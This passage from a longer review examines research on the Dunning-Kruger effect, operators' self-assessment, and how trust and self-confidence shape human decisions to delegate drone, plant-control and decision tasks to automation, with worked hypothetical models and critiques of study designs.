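There is a little evidence on drone operators themselves. In *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions* (2017), Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues had 60 participants (video game players, private pilots and professional pilots) each make 21 decisions during a simulated cargo flight. As the danger rose, participants became less confident and less accurate, and their confidence predicted their accuracy less well. All three groups were more confident in decisions that left the aircraft in control than in decisions to intervene manually.

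### The Dunning–Kruger effect

The best-known claim about self-assessment is that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested Cornell students on humour, logic and grammar. In one of the four studies, 45 students answered 20 logic questions and then estimated their score and their rank. The bottom quarter got 9.6 right on average and thought they had got 14.2. They scored at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. The top quarter got 16.9 right on average and thought they had got 14.0. They scored at the 86th percentile but placed themselves at the 68th.

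Kruger and Dunning attribute this to a "dual burden". To notice a grammatical mistake, a writer needs the same knowledge needed to avoid it. People who lack that knowledge therefore make the mistake and fail to notice it.

To test whether training improves self-assessment, researchers gave 140 students ten logic problems and then taught a random half of them how to solve such problems. Afterwards the students marked their own papers. Among those who scored in the bottom quarter, the trained students correctly identified whether their answers were right or wrong on 9.3 of the ten problems on average, against 3.5 for the untrained. These trained students also lowered their average estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, which was about right, while the untrained students raised theirs slightly. This is good evidence that knowing a subject helps people find their mistakes in it. It is weaker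 evidence that poor performers are unusually bad at seeing their own mistakes, since anyone marks a paper better after learning how to get the answers.

### Whether the pattern is an artefact

Critics have argued that the Dunning-Kruger chart would look much the same even if unskilled people judged their own ability as well as everyone else. Suppose 100 inspectors all have a true average of 14 successes in 20, and all correctly say "14". On a given test, some will score 11 and others 17 by luck. If a researcher sorts them by score, the bottom group will appear to overestimate itself by three and the top group to underestimate itself by three because of regression to the mean, even though every inspector judged their own ability correctly. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* attributes this pattern to "double dipping", in which researchers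 use the same score to rank people and then to work out their error.

Kruger and Dunning had anticipated the objection, and replied that regression alone should produce errors of similar size at both ends, whereas the errors they found were much larger at the bottom. *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) explains this difference by combining regression with a general tendency to rate oneself above average. For example, if all 100 inspectors are slightly optimistic and say "15", the bottom group's estimates are four too high and the top group's are only two too low.

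Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, go further and attribute the whole pattern to the limits of the grading scale. A student who will score 95 out of 100 has little room to guess too high, and one who will score 5 has little room to guess too low. They asked 665 economics students in Moscow to predict their grade halfway through a statistics exam, with a bonus mark for coming within three points. A model with random errors and limits at 0 and 100 reproduced the pattern. However, when the model used errors of about 13 points, as the students actually made, it fitted the weaker students well but the stronger ones badly. It fitted both only when the errors were set to about 30 points. The limits must have some effect, but this is weak evidence that they explain the whole pattern.

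Defenders of the original account have responded with new data. Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware*, report five studies in which poor performers still lacked insight in real-world settings and when offered incentives to be accurate. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, repeated the grammar and logic studies with about 4,000 people each, enough to see the shape of the curve rather than just four averages.

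Their model treats people as reasonable statisticians who combine a prior belief about their ability with evidence from each question. The evidence is imperfect, because people are sometimes wrong about whether they got a question right. If someone answers correctly with probability p, and misjudges an answer with probability ε, the share of questions they believe they got right is:

**(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)**

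A person who gets 30 percent of answers right and misjudges one answer in ten will believe they got 34 percent right. If they misjudge four in ten, they will believe they got 46 percent right. Prior beliefs alone can produce a Dunning–Kruger pattern even if this rate of misjudgment, ε, is the same for everyone. But the model fitted the data better when ε was higher for low scorers, meaning that they were worse at telling which of their answers were right.

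McIntosh and colleagues ran what is probably the most direct test of the dual burden. They avoided double dipping by ranking 151 students and graduates on one set of 48 visual puzzles and measuring their errors on a separate set of 90, with a confidence rating from 1 to 4 after each. The pattern still appeared, so regression to the mean could not fully explain it. In the puzzle ratings, poor performers were less confident than good ones, contrary to the popular stereotype. Their resolution was lower, but their metacognitive efficiency was not, so they seemed to use the information they had about as well as anyone else. In a statistical model of the causes, differences in performance alone accounted for the pattern, and differences in insight slightly weakened it.

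This probably happens because people give a vague and fairly optimistic answer when asked how they did overall. If everyone estimates 75 percent, a person who scored 75 will seem to judge their own performance much better than a person who scored 55.

### What the dispute changes for operators

Jansen and colleagues and McIntosh and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that low scorers are worse at telling which answers are right. They differ over whether this weakness causes the inflated overall estimates, and over whether it is a separate deficit or just follows from knowing less.

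For an operator, the shared finding matters most. A weak operator is likely to be in Ruth's position or worse, perhaps able to learn that the machine is better overall but less able to recognize the cases where it isn't. The people with the most to gain from delegating would then be the least able to judge when to do it.

The cause of an overestimate doesn't matter much when an operator is deciding whether to hand work to a machine. An inspector who succeeds 55 percent of the time but estimates 75 percent will keep work they should hand to a machine that succeeds 65 percent of the time, whether the overestimate comes from a lack of insight or from a vague default. Regression to the mean is the exception, because the apparent overestimate then comes partly from error in the test. An employer who tests pilots once and labels the bottom quarter "unskilled and unaware" will include some who merely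 had a bad day, and should test them again first.

The results also suggest that bravado is a poor guide to which operators are dangerous. In McIntosh and colleagues' puzzles, the weakest people were the least sure of individual answers. Averages also hide differences between individuals. A critic of the Dunning-Kruger effect writing for Social Science Space reports that nearly 80 percent of unskilled students estimated their ability fairly well and 3.9 percent significantly underestimated it, which leaves roughly one in six who overestimated it. That is far fewer than the stereotype implies, but the same share of inspectors would still be a lot of people.

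The accuracy of self-assessment seems to depend on task difficulty as well as skill. In three of the four years that Magnus and Peresetsky studied, students predicted grades about three or four points too low on average. In the remaining year, grades were unusually low, perhaps because the exam was harder, and students predicted about five points too high. If operators behave similarly, someone who assesses themselves accurately in calm weather could overestimate themselves in a gale, even if they are no more confident than before.

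It is uncertain whether any of these findings from students and puzzles apply to flying. Kruger and Dunning expected their effect to be weaker for physical skills, where a person can know what a good golf shot looks like and see that their own is poor. But McIntosh and colleagues found the same pattern when people pointed at dots, so physical tasks can show it too. The dual-burden argument suggests where to look for it in flying.

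Operators can tell when they are flying a drone badly by hand because it visibly wobbles. Mistakes in monitoring are harder for them to notice. An operator who doesn't know what a failing navigation system looks like will miss the failure, and for the same reason won't know that they missed it.

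## The argument that safe delegation needs accurate self-assessment

An operator who misses failures without realising it has a false belief about their own monitoring. The belief endangers people only if the operator acts on it. The claim that delegation is safe only if operators judge their own competence accurately therefore depends on five premises:

1. The operator decides who does what.
2. The right choice depends on how the operator's competence compares with the machine's.
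3. Operators act on what they believe about their own competence.
4. False beliefs produce unsafe choices that nothing else catches.
5. Accurate self-assessment is attainable.

If premises 1 to 4 are true, operators need accurate self-assessment to delegate safely. Premise 5 matters because a safety rule is useless if nobody can follow it.

Some of these premises can fail in obvious ways. Designers or employers sometimes make the choice instead of the operator, a colleague or a software limit may catch a bad choice before it does harm, and people may be unable to judge themselves well enough. The problems with premises 2 and 3 are less obvious because both look more like common sense. Choosing correctly often takes less self-knowledge than premise 2 suggests, and operators' beliefs about themselves are only one influence on what they choose.

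### What a wrong self-estimate costs

The rule behind premise 2 is to give the task to whoever does it better. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) apply it to alarm systems in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*: operators should rely on their own judgment when they can tell a real problem from a harmless one better than the system can, and otherwise rely on the system even though it makes mistakes.

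A simple hypothetical model shows how much self-knowledge this rule requires. Let h be the operator's success rate at a task and m the machine's. The operator knows m, estimates h, and keeps the task if the estimate is higher than m. An error in the estimate leads to the wrong choice only if it puts the estimate on the opposite side of m from h, in which case the success rate is lower by |h − m|.

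Suppose the drone succeeds 80 percent of the time. An inspector who succeeds 40 percent of the time but believes it is 70 percent still hands the task over, so the 30-point error does not lower the success rate. Another inspector, who succeeds 78 percent of the time but believes it is 82 percent, keeps the task, so an error of only four points lowers the success rate by two points.

Now suppose that operators' estimates of themselves vary randomly around the truth, with normally distributed errors of spread (standard deviation) s. On average, the loss is:

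**expected loss = |h − m| × Φ(−|h − m| / s)**

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the whole term gives the chance that an error is large enough to put the estimate on the wrong side of m. With a spread of 10 percentage points, the results are:

| Gap between operator and machine | Chance of the wrong choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 46% | 0.5 points |
| 5 points | 31% | 1.5 points |
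| 10 points | 16% | 1.6 points |
| 20 points | 2% | 0.5 points |
| 30 points | 0.1% | 0.04 points |

When the gap is tiny, the operator is almost guessing, but a wrong choice loses very little. A wrong choice would lose much more if the gap were large, but operators would almost never make one. The expected loss is greatest when the gap is about three quarters of s, the spread of operators' errors. It is then about 0.17 × s, or 1.7 points in this example. Halving the spread would halve that maximum.

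How much 1.5 points matters depends on the task. It means 15 more blurred photographs in every 1,000, which the inspector can retake, but it would also mean 15 more failed landings in every 1,000 attempts.

The formula assumes that operators are as likely to underrate themselves as to overrate themselves. A consistent bias can cause much larger losses. If the spread stays the same but estimates are 15 points too high on average, an operator who is 10 points worse than the machine keeps the task 69 percent of the time and loses 6.9 points on average, instead of 1.6. An equally overconfident operator who is 10 points *better* than the machine loses almost nothing, because overconfidence makes them more likely to keep the task, which is the right choice. If weak performers overestimate themselves most, as in Kruger and Dunning's tests, then the bias is greatest among the operators it harms most.

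The operator also has to estimate the machine's success rate, and an error in that estimate does as much harm as an equal error in self-assessment. If both estimates have independent errors with a spread of 10 points, the largest expected loss rises from 1.7 points to 2.4. Errors in the same direction can cancel, though. An inspector who thinks a joint is easier to photograph than it is might overrate both themselves and the drone by 15 points, and would still choose correctly. The operator therefore needs an accurate comparison between the two. Accurate self-assessment helps, but it isn't always necessary and isn't enough by itself.

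Success rates also settle the choice only if all failures are equally bad. If the inspector's failures are mostly blurred photographs and the drone's are mostly collisions, the inspector should sometimes fly despite the lower success rate.

The operator and the machine can sometimes do better together than either could alone, an option the operator would miss by asking only which of them is better. Wiczorek and Meyer think the operator and machine should share a decision only when their abilities complement each other, for example because they use different information. Suppose an inspector and a program each find 80 percent of cracks, and their misses are independent. If the inspector follows up everything that either of them flags, they will catch 96 percent of cracks but also have more false alarms.

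### When the operator stays on as a monitor

So far we have assumed that the operator does nothing after handing over the task. But under supervisory control the operator remains the backup, so the choice is between flying by hand and letting the machine fly with the same operator ready to take over.

Take another made-up case. An operator succeeds at 98 percent of manoeuvres by hand, and the machine succeeds at 95 percent unaided. The operator believes they would rescue 90 percent of the machine's failures, but in fact they would rescue only 20 percent:

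- **Expected success:** 95% + (5% × 0.9) = 99.5%
- **Actual success:** 95% + (5% × 0.2) = 96%

The operator hands over the flying expecting to improve on a 98 percent success rate, but gets 96 percent. Failures double from two in 100 to four. The whole loss comes from the operator's false belief about how well they can monitor the automation and take over.

Overconfidence can lead operators to delegate too little, if they overrate their flying, or too much, if they overrate their ability to take over when the automation fails. Operators who overrate both could err in either direction, depending on which ability they overrate more.

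As before, only an error that crosses a threshold matters. Delegation is the better choice here if the operator would rescue more than 60 percent of the machine's failures. In general, when the operator is better than the machine, the threshold is:

**(h − m) / (1 − m)**

An operator who believes they would rescue 95 percent of the machine's failures, and would actually rescue 65 percent, is very overconfident but still right to delegate. A better machine lowers the rescue rate needed to justify delegating, to 33 percent if the machine's own success rate rises to 97 percent. But the operator's actual rescue rate may fall too, because operators watch a reliable machine less.

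### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

These calculations assume that operators compare their own competence with the machine's and act on the result. Gao and Lee (2006) warn against relying on this assumption in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*. They discuss an earlier analysis by Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman of whether a person or a machine should handle a simple failure-detection task, and say that such an analysis can guide designers but doesn't describe how people decide.

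The best-known evidence on how operators decide whether to delegate comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could run by hand or with automatic controllers. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with the plant, and Lee and Neville Moray published a paper on the work under the same title in 1994. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant manually, while Lee introduced faults and tracked which controllers they used.

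After a fault, trust changed over several trials rather than all at once. Trust and self-confidence together corresponded to how operators divided the work. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, give the equation that Lee and Moray used to predict how much an operator would use automatic control:

**use now = φ × previous use + A₁ × (trust − self-confidence) + A₂ × individual bias + random variation**

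The weight φ measures how far operators repeat what they did before. A₁ measures how strongly they respond to the difference between trust and self-confidence, and A₂ allows for a personal leaning towards manual control. The model accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. Another of Lee's experiments, which used different faults, had similar results, and the personal leanings in it matched operators' general attitudes towards automation.

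This is good evidence that self-confidence has some effect on the choice, but the percentages overstate that effect because they are for the whole equation, which also includes habit and personal bias. If φ were 0.6, and an operator had used automation all the time in the last trial, the equation would predict 60 percent automation use in this one before adding the effects of trust and self-confidence. A model based only on operators' previous behaviour might also have predicted much of what they did.

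In Lee's last experiment, operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it. This complicates the monitoring calculation above, because an operator who estimates their rescue rate from a period of distrust could overestimate what they would catch after coming to trust the machine.

A failed replication also gives some reason for caution about the wider line of research. According to FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, a 2021 attempt to repeat a related pasteuriser study by Bonnie Muir and Moray did not reproduce the original patterns. The original study was about trust, so the failure does not directly contradict Lee and Moray's finding on self-confidence, but the task and methods were similar.

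### Gao and Lee's decision model

Lee and Moray's equation predicts what operators will do without explaining how they come to do it. Gao and Lee's model describes the process in four steps, which repeat as the operator works:

1. The operator observes how the machine and manual control perform, and updates a belief about the capability of each.
2. Trust moves part of the way towards the belief about the machine, and self-confidence moves part of the way towards the belief about manual control.
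3. The operator's preference for automatic control equals trust minus self-confidence.
4. The operator changes from one kind of control to the other only when the preference passes a threshold.

For self-confidence, the second step is:

**new self-confidence = (1 − k) × old self-confidence + k × current belief + random variation**

Trust follows the same rule. Gao and Lee set k at 0.5, so each update moves halfway to the current belief. With their threshold of 0.27, an operator using the automation keeps using it until the preference falls below −0.27, and an operator in manual control stays there until the preference rises above 0.27.

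The threshold can lead to bad choices even when all of an operator's beliefs are true. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the machine's capability is 1.0 and the operator's is 0.9. The preference starts at 0.1 and the machine is in control. A fault then cuts the machine's capability to 0.4. The machine's capability minus the operator's is now −0.5, so the preference falls to −0.2 at the first step and −0.35 at the second, and the operator takes over. When the machine recovers, the preference climbs back towards 0.1. But the operator won't hand back control until it reaches 0.27, so they continue by hand even though they know the machine is better by 0.1, unless a random fluctuation pushes the preference that high.

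Gao and Lee tested the model on data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange-juice pasteuriser in four-minute trials. Faults affected automatic control in some trials and manual control in others. Some participants heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant, and the rest heard meaningless noise. Almost everyone used only one kind of control in each trial, which is why the model needs a threshold. Across the four experimental conditions, the model explained between 74 and 79 percent of the variation in reliance.

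In the simulations, reliance changed steeply as trust rose above self-confidence. In Gao and Lee's fitted curve, the chance of automatic control is about 61 percent when trust and self-confidence are equal, 88 percent when trust is 0.3 higher, and 25 percent when trust is 0.3 lower.

This fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gao and Lee chose the model's parameter values partly by searching for ones that fitted the same data. They acknowledge that a good fit is not a sufficient test and that the model needs data from other tasks. A bigger problem for premise 3 is that, in the model, faults in manual control completely determine the operator's capability, so everyone has the same capability in a given trial. The experiment shows that people use manual control less when it stops working properly, but it doesn't show that a poor pilot with working controls will act on a belief about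 their own skill.

The model suggests how an operator's false belief about their own skill could last. Every trial began in automatic control, so operators always saw how well the automation performed, but they saw how well they performed manually only if they took over. In the simulations, starting with a low opinion of the automation made little difference because operators soon saw how it performed, while starting with a low opinion of their own manual control made a large difference. An operator who underestimates their own flying may never take manual control, and so never discover the mistake.

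### High trust and high self-confidence together

Lee and Moray's equation and Gao and Lee's model both subtract self-confidence from trust. An operator who is high on both gets the same result as one who is low on both, so the models predict that the two will behave alike if nothing else differs.

Williams and colleagues think this leaves something out, citing earlier research suggesting that operators with both high trust and high self-confidence prefer more automation. Their model treats trust and self-confidence as hidden states, each either high or low, that can affect each other. They infer these states from what people do and report, then estimate the probability of moving from one combination to another, given what the automation does and how the person scored in the previous trial.

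The model was trained and tested on 340 people who played a game with automated help. The results confirmed that the difference between trust and self-confidence does not account for every combination of the two. Playing the game is very different from flying an aircraft, but the sample is much larger than those in the pasteuriser experiments.

The monitoring example offers one possible explanation. Self-confidence can be a reason to delegate when operators feel sure they could rescue a failing machine, and those who doubt they could take over in time may prefer to fly throughout. Experiments that ask only about confidence in doing the task by hand cannot separate it from confidence in taking over, so they may underestimate how much people act on beliefs about themselves.

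*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) provides more direct evidence that self-confidence affects delegation. In the study, 240 American adults faced three sets of ten problems: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. For each problem, participants either answered it themselves or let a simulated AI answer. The AI was right on 30 percent of the grammar problems, 60 percent of the travel problems and 90 percent of the picture problems. After each problem, participants saw the correct answer and again rated their own ability and the AI's accuracy from 0 to 100.

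People delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate, and less when they were confident in themselves. In a statistical model that included both ratings, the coefficient was 1.92 for belief in the AI's accuracy and −1.54 for self-confidence. For someone with an even chance of delegating, a 20-point rise in belief in the AI's accuracy would raise that chance to about 59 percent, while the same rise in self-confidence would lower it to about 42 percent.

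Self-confidence therefore had its own effect, though a somewhat smaller one than belief in the AI. The self-confidence ratings people gave before their first problem weren't a reliable predictor. Operators may need some feedback on a task before their self-confidence guides what they delegate. If so, a briefing that corrects their self-assessment may do little until they have tried the task.

Participants also judged the AI partly on its work at other tasks. For every ten points higher they rated it at the end of one task, they rated it about three points higher at the start of the next, although the tasks were unrelated. An operator could make the same mistake by overrating a drone's ability to find cracks because it flies well. Their comparison of the drone's ability with their own would then be wrong, even if they judged their own ability accurately.

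### Workload, task type and the urge to take part

If people always acted on beliefs about their competence, other features of the situation should affect their choices only by changing those beliefs. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested this in three experiments. In the first, participants managed a simulated warehouse while doing another task. They used the automation more when they trusted it more and were less confident in themselves. Making the task harder changed neither their self-confidence nor how much they used the automation, which is consistent with premise 3.

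In Patton's other experiments, participants had to detect hostile ships. When the task had four levels of difficulty, automation use differed between the easiest and the hardest. How hard the work felt also influenced automation use, as did changes in the difference between participants' trust in the automation and their self-confidence. People may hand over a task they would do well because they have too much to do. That can be sensible if it frees them for something more important, but it isn't a judgement about who does the task better.

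Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment is harder to reconcile with premise 3. They asked 80 students to sort good products from faulty ones by the length of bars on a screen, first alone and then with an automated adviser. The adviser was right 90 percent of the time for half of the students and 70 percent of the time for the other half. They designed the task so that people working alone would have an accuracy between those two rates. The students rated their confidence in their own decisions after working alone, and their trust in the adviser after a training session with it.

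Trust predicted how far students relied on the adviser when it passed a product (a correlation of 0.31), but self-confidence did not predict whether they followed its advice. On average, students trusted the worse adviser less than they trusted themselves, but they still gave its advice some weight, so their d′, a measure of how well they told good products from faulty ones, fell from about 1.8 alone to 1.6 with its advice. Students with the better adviser relied on it too little. Its d′ was 2.6, while theirs was 2.0 without feedback on their decisions and 2.5 with feedback.

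The study's design may have hidden some of the effect of self-confidence. Each student rated their self-confidence on a single five-point scale, and most of the ratings were close together, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The students also never had to choose between doing the task and handing it over, since they could weigh the advice differently each time. But the result counts against the simplest version of premise 3, in which people compare trust with self-confidence and go with whichever is higher.

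Wiczorek and Meyer's explanation is that people treat the adviser as a teammate, so they feel they should both use its help and contribute themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer also discuss an earlier study of advice between people, in which even experts accepted about 20 percent of novices' advice. If this explanation is right, an operator may take back part of a task without believing they are better at it.

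*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a simulator study of 17 US Army aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes, in which they had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time. They could switch on automation for any of these tasks on their own initiative, and a prompt suggested it if their performance dropped. The automation was 70 percent reliable in half of the trials and 90 percent in the other half.

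Neither the aviators' general trust in automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. What they delegated unprompted depended on the task:

| Task | Delegated unprompted, out of 68 opportunities |
|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 |
| Tracking a target | 51 |
| Communications | 25 |
| Monitoring systems | 24 |

The pilots' workload predicted whether they accepted a prompt. On average, they rated their workload at 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. They used the 70 percent automation about as much as the 90 percent automation. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the pilots may have thought both were good enough when they had four things to do at once.

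Pilots may still take their own competence into account, since Ranes and colleagues measured trust but not self-confidence. The aviators may have delegated resource management and tracking because they felt less able to do them, in which case the type of task would have been a proxy for self-confidence. Ranes and colleagues favour another explanation, that the aviators delegated these tasks because they need continuous attention. The sample of 17 people was also too small to rule out a moderate effect of trust.

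The findings undermine the idea that pilots carefully compare success rates. A 20-point difference in the machine's reliability had no detectable effect on what these pilots handed over, even though it is larger than many of the gaps that decide who should do a task. The more they used the automation, the better they scored, so some could have gained by delegating more.

### How far a false belief changes the choice

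Premise 3 is true in a weak form. Self-confidence probably makes people less willing to delegate, and Biswas and colleagues found this even after allowing for what people thought of the AI. But trust, habit, workload and the type of task also affect the choice, and in some experiments self-confidence had no detectable effect. The result also depends on which kind of self-confidence the researchers measured, since confidence in one's flying and confidence in one's monitoring can have opposite effects on willingness to delegate.

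Biswas and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much a false belief about one's own competence lowers success. Suppose an operator is 10 points worse than the machine, would delegate half of the time if they judged themselves correctly, and overrates themselves by 20 points. If they behaved like the average participant, they would keep about eight more tasks in every 100, which would lower overall success by about 0.8 points. If they always gave the task to whichever party they thought better, as the simple model assumes, they would keep every task, and the overestimate would lower success by the full 10 points.

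The smaller figure is an average over people answering questions online, and an operator who acts more firmly on their self-confidence would lose more. But the estimate also implies that better self-assessment would help only to a limited extent. If the same operator judged themselves perfectly, they would still keep half of the tasks, even though the machine does them all better. An inspector may know that the drone is steadier in wind and still fly by hand out of habit. They may also hand over a joint because the battery warning has just come on, even though they could photograph it better themselves.

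## Overestimating one's skill and taking control beyond it

Even if an operator's false belief about their own skill changes few choices, one of those choices could wreck a drone. Premise 4 is that false beliefs lead to unsafe choices that nothing else corrects. Testing this premise for overconfident operators means checking whether they take control in situations they can't handle, and whether they have more accidents as a result.

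### Drone trainees who crashed

The most direct evidence comes from Mary Cummings's group at Duke University, which has studied people learning to fly inspection drones using the view from the onboard camera. In *Assessing the impact of autonomy and overconfidence in UAV first-person view training* (2021), Li, Cummings and Welton report that overconfident trainees spent too much time controlling the drone's small movements and were 15 times more likely to crash.

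Cummings, Li and Zhu (2022) found in *Modeling operator self-assessment in human-autonomy teaming settings* that overconfident pilots tended to attempt three-axis instead of two-axis control, and that they crashed more. A pilot who flies forwards while turning controls two axes, and climbing at the same time adds a third. Each extra axis is one more movement to correct, so the overconfident pilots were probably choosing a harder way to fly.

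To identify these strategies, Cummings and her co-authors used hidden Markov models, which infer unseen states from a sequence of visible events. For a drone, the events are the operator's control inputs and the states are different patterns of control. Researchers usually build such a model in five steps:

1. They turn each flight into a list of inputs, such as "forwards", "forwards and turn" or "pause".
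2. They assume that at every moment the operator is in one of a few unseen states, each of which makes some inputs more likely than others.
3. A computer estimates how often each state produces each input, and how often operators move from one state to another. It adjusts these estimates until the recorded lists are as probable as it can make them.
4. The researchers compare models with different numbers of states, and add a state only if it improves the fit enough to justify the complexity.
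5. They look at the inputs typical of each state and give it a name, such as "travelling" or "close work".

In a made-up example, 5 percent of inputs in the travelling state use three axes, compared with 40 percent in close work. If the operator is equally likely to be in either state, a three-axis input raises the chance that they are doing close work from 50 percent to 40 / (40 + 5), or 89 percent. The full calculation also uses the inputs before and after that one.

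Researchers can then compare the patterns of overconfident operators with those of everyone else. But the model contains only actions, and the researchers choose the names of the states. An operator may use three axes because they think they are skilled, are in a hurry, or are struggling to recover a drone that is already drifting.

Such a model also needs enough flights. Zhu (2021), in *Development and Comparison of Operator Strategy Models*, tested this on a large set of records from a supervisory control video game and found that at least 30 sequences were needed to represent the strategies of all the players. An experiment that sorts trainees by how well they judge themselves can easily have fewer than 30 flights in the smaller group.

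### What else could explain the crashes

The link between overconfidence and crashing depends partly on how researchers measure overconfidence. If they subtract a trainee's performance score from the trainee's self-rating, and a crash lowers the performance score, then a crash raises measured overconfidence by definition. For example, two trainees might both rate themselves 8 out of 10 and fly equally well until a gust pushes one into a wall. That trainee's score drops to 4, so only that trainee counts as overconfident. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for the rating before the flight and comparing it with performance on a separate test.

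Poor skill could also cause both the crash and the misjudgement. In a hypothetical group of 100 trainees, half are weak pilots and half are strong. 40 percent of the weak pilots and 10 percent of the strong ones crash, regardless of their confidence. If 40 of the weak pilots but only ten of the strong ones are overconfident, 17 of the 50 overconfident trainees will crash, against eight of the other 50. The overconfident trainees crash about twice as often, even though confidence has no effect in this example.

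Twice as often is far less than 15 times as often, so differences in skill would have to be much larger to produce the whole effect that Li, Cummings and Welton report. This is some reason to think that overconfidence itself contributed. The finding about three-axis control also supports this, because it suggests how a false belief could lead to a crash.

Very large ratios often come from small samples. If six of ten overconfident trainees crashed and two of 22 others did, the odds of a crash would be 15 times higher for the overconfident group. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to about 100, and if two of the six had not crashed, the ratio would fall below 7. The overconfident group's probability of crashing would be 60 percent, less than seven times the other group's 9 percent, so it matters whether "15 times more likely" refers to odds or probabilities.

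People can also choose the wrong kind of control without overrating themselves. *The Impact of Skill-based Training Across Different Levels of Autonomy* (Kim, 2018) compared drone operators who trained on manual control, supervisory control or both. As Kim expected, those trained only on supervisory control did better than those trained only on manual control. But the group trained on both did surprisingly badly, and Kim concludes that extra training can degrade existing skills. *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues), which used hidden Markov models, also found that people who had learned both kinds of control were less able to choose the right action at the right time than people who had learned only supervisory control. Someone who saw only their inputs might mistake this difficulty for overconfidence.

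An experiment's design can also encourage risky flying. In the training experiment with the mock-up reactor, Duke University offered a $100 gift certificate for the fastest mission with a correct reading of the control panel, which gave participants a reason to hurry. Participants could also repeat the final practice flight until they passed, according to Duke University's *Training Overview*. Someone who passes that flight one time in five has about a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. They would then begin the mission with weak skills but judge their ability by a recent success.

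### People who reject good advice

Operators can also overrate themselves in tasks with no physical danger and reject help that would improve their decisions. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested this with 249 people who answered logic questions online. For each question, participants chose one of four answers, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They answered two sets of six questions, with four other questions in between, and the AI was right on four of the six in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

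On the first set, 101 people overestimated their score. They did much worse than the others and were less willing to accept the AI's answers:

| First set of six questions | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 50% | 53% | 32% |
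| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

Anyone who accepted all of the AI's answers would have got 67 percent right, 22 points more than the overestimators scored. He and colleagues conclude that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance on the AI.

The last row of the table shows that overestimators were no better than the other groups at keeping right answers when the AI was wrong. If they were simply stubborn, they should have been better at this. They seem to have been reluctant to take advice and also to have had trouble telling good advice from bad. This row is based on few decisions, though, because each person received wrong advice on only two questions in the set.

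A bigger problem with using the study to test premise 4 is that He and colleagues measured overestimation and reliance on the same six questions, so rejecting good advice could itself make someone an overestimator. Two people might both expect to get four answers right. One accepts correct advice on one question and gets four, while the other rejects it and gets three. Only the second has overestimated their score, although both rated themselves the same.

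Luck could produce a similar result, as it can in tests of the Dunning–Kruger effect. If everyone had a two-thirds chance of getting each question right and correctly expected to get four out of six, 32 percent of people would get fewer than four by chance and count as overestimators, with an average score of 44 percent. In the experiment, 41 percent of people overestimated their score, and they averaged 45 percent. This crude model fits the underestimators less well, since it predicts an average of 88 percent and they averaged 72.

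The estimates also included the AI's help, so they did not measure only how participants rated their own competence. A person who expected to get five right might have thought highly of themselves or of the AI.

An earlier study by Schaffer and colleagues, which He and colleagues discuss, avoids some of these problems. People who considered themselves very familiar with the kind of task trusted an intelligent assistant more but relied on it less. Familiarity is a cruder measure than an estimated score, but it does not change when someone rejects good advice. The lower reliance also fits Biswas and colleagues' finding that self-confidence makes people less willing to delegate.

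### A tutorial with mixed results

He and colleagues also tried to correct people's opinions of their own skill. For about half of the participants, the four questions between the two sets were a tutorial. After each question, they saw the right answer and, if theirs was wrong, an explanation of why. The AI was wrong on two of the four. The other participants answered the same questions without feedback.

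Of the people who had the tutorial, 87 had misjudged their score on the first set. Their average error fell from 1.67 questions on the first set to 1.14 on the second. Their answers and their use of the AI's advice changed as follows:

| Group and measure | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| **50 overestimators:** right answers | 46% | 51% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 24% | 36% |
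| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 29% | 52% |
| **37 underestimators:** right answers | 73% | 55% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 68% | 45% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 72% | 30% |

The underestimators' losses were statistically significant. He and colleagues used a stricter threshold for significance because they were testing several hypotheses, and the overestimators' gains did not meet it.

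He and colleagues suggest two reasons why the tutorial may have harmed people who underestimated themselves. Some may have gained so much confidence that they began to overestimate themselves, and others may have lost trust in the AI after seeing its mistakes. A later experiment makes the second explanation more plausible. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and some of them practised finding errors in an AI's advice and explanations. The exercise was meant to help people rely on the AI when they should, but they relied on it less afterwards.

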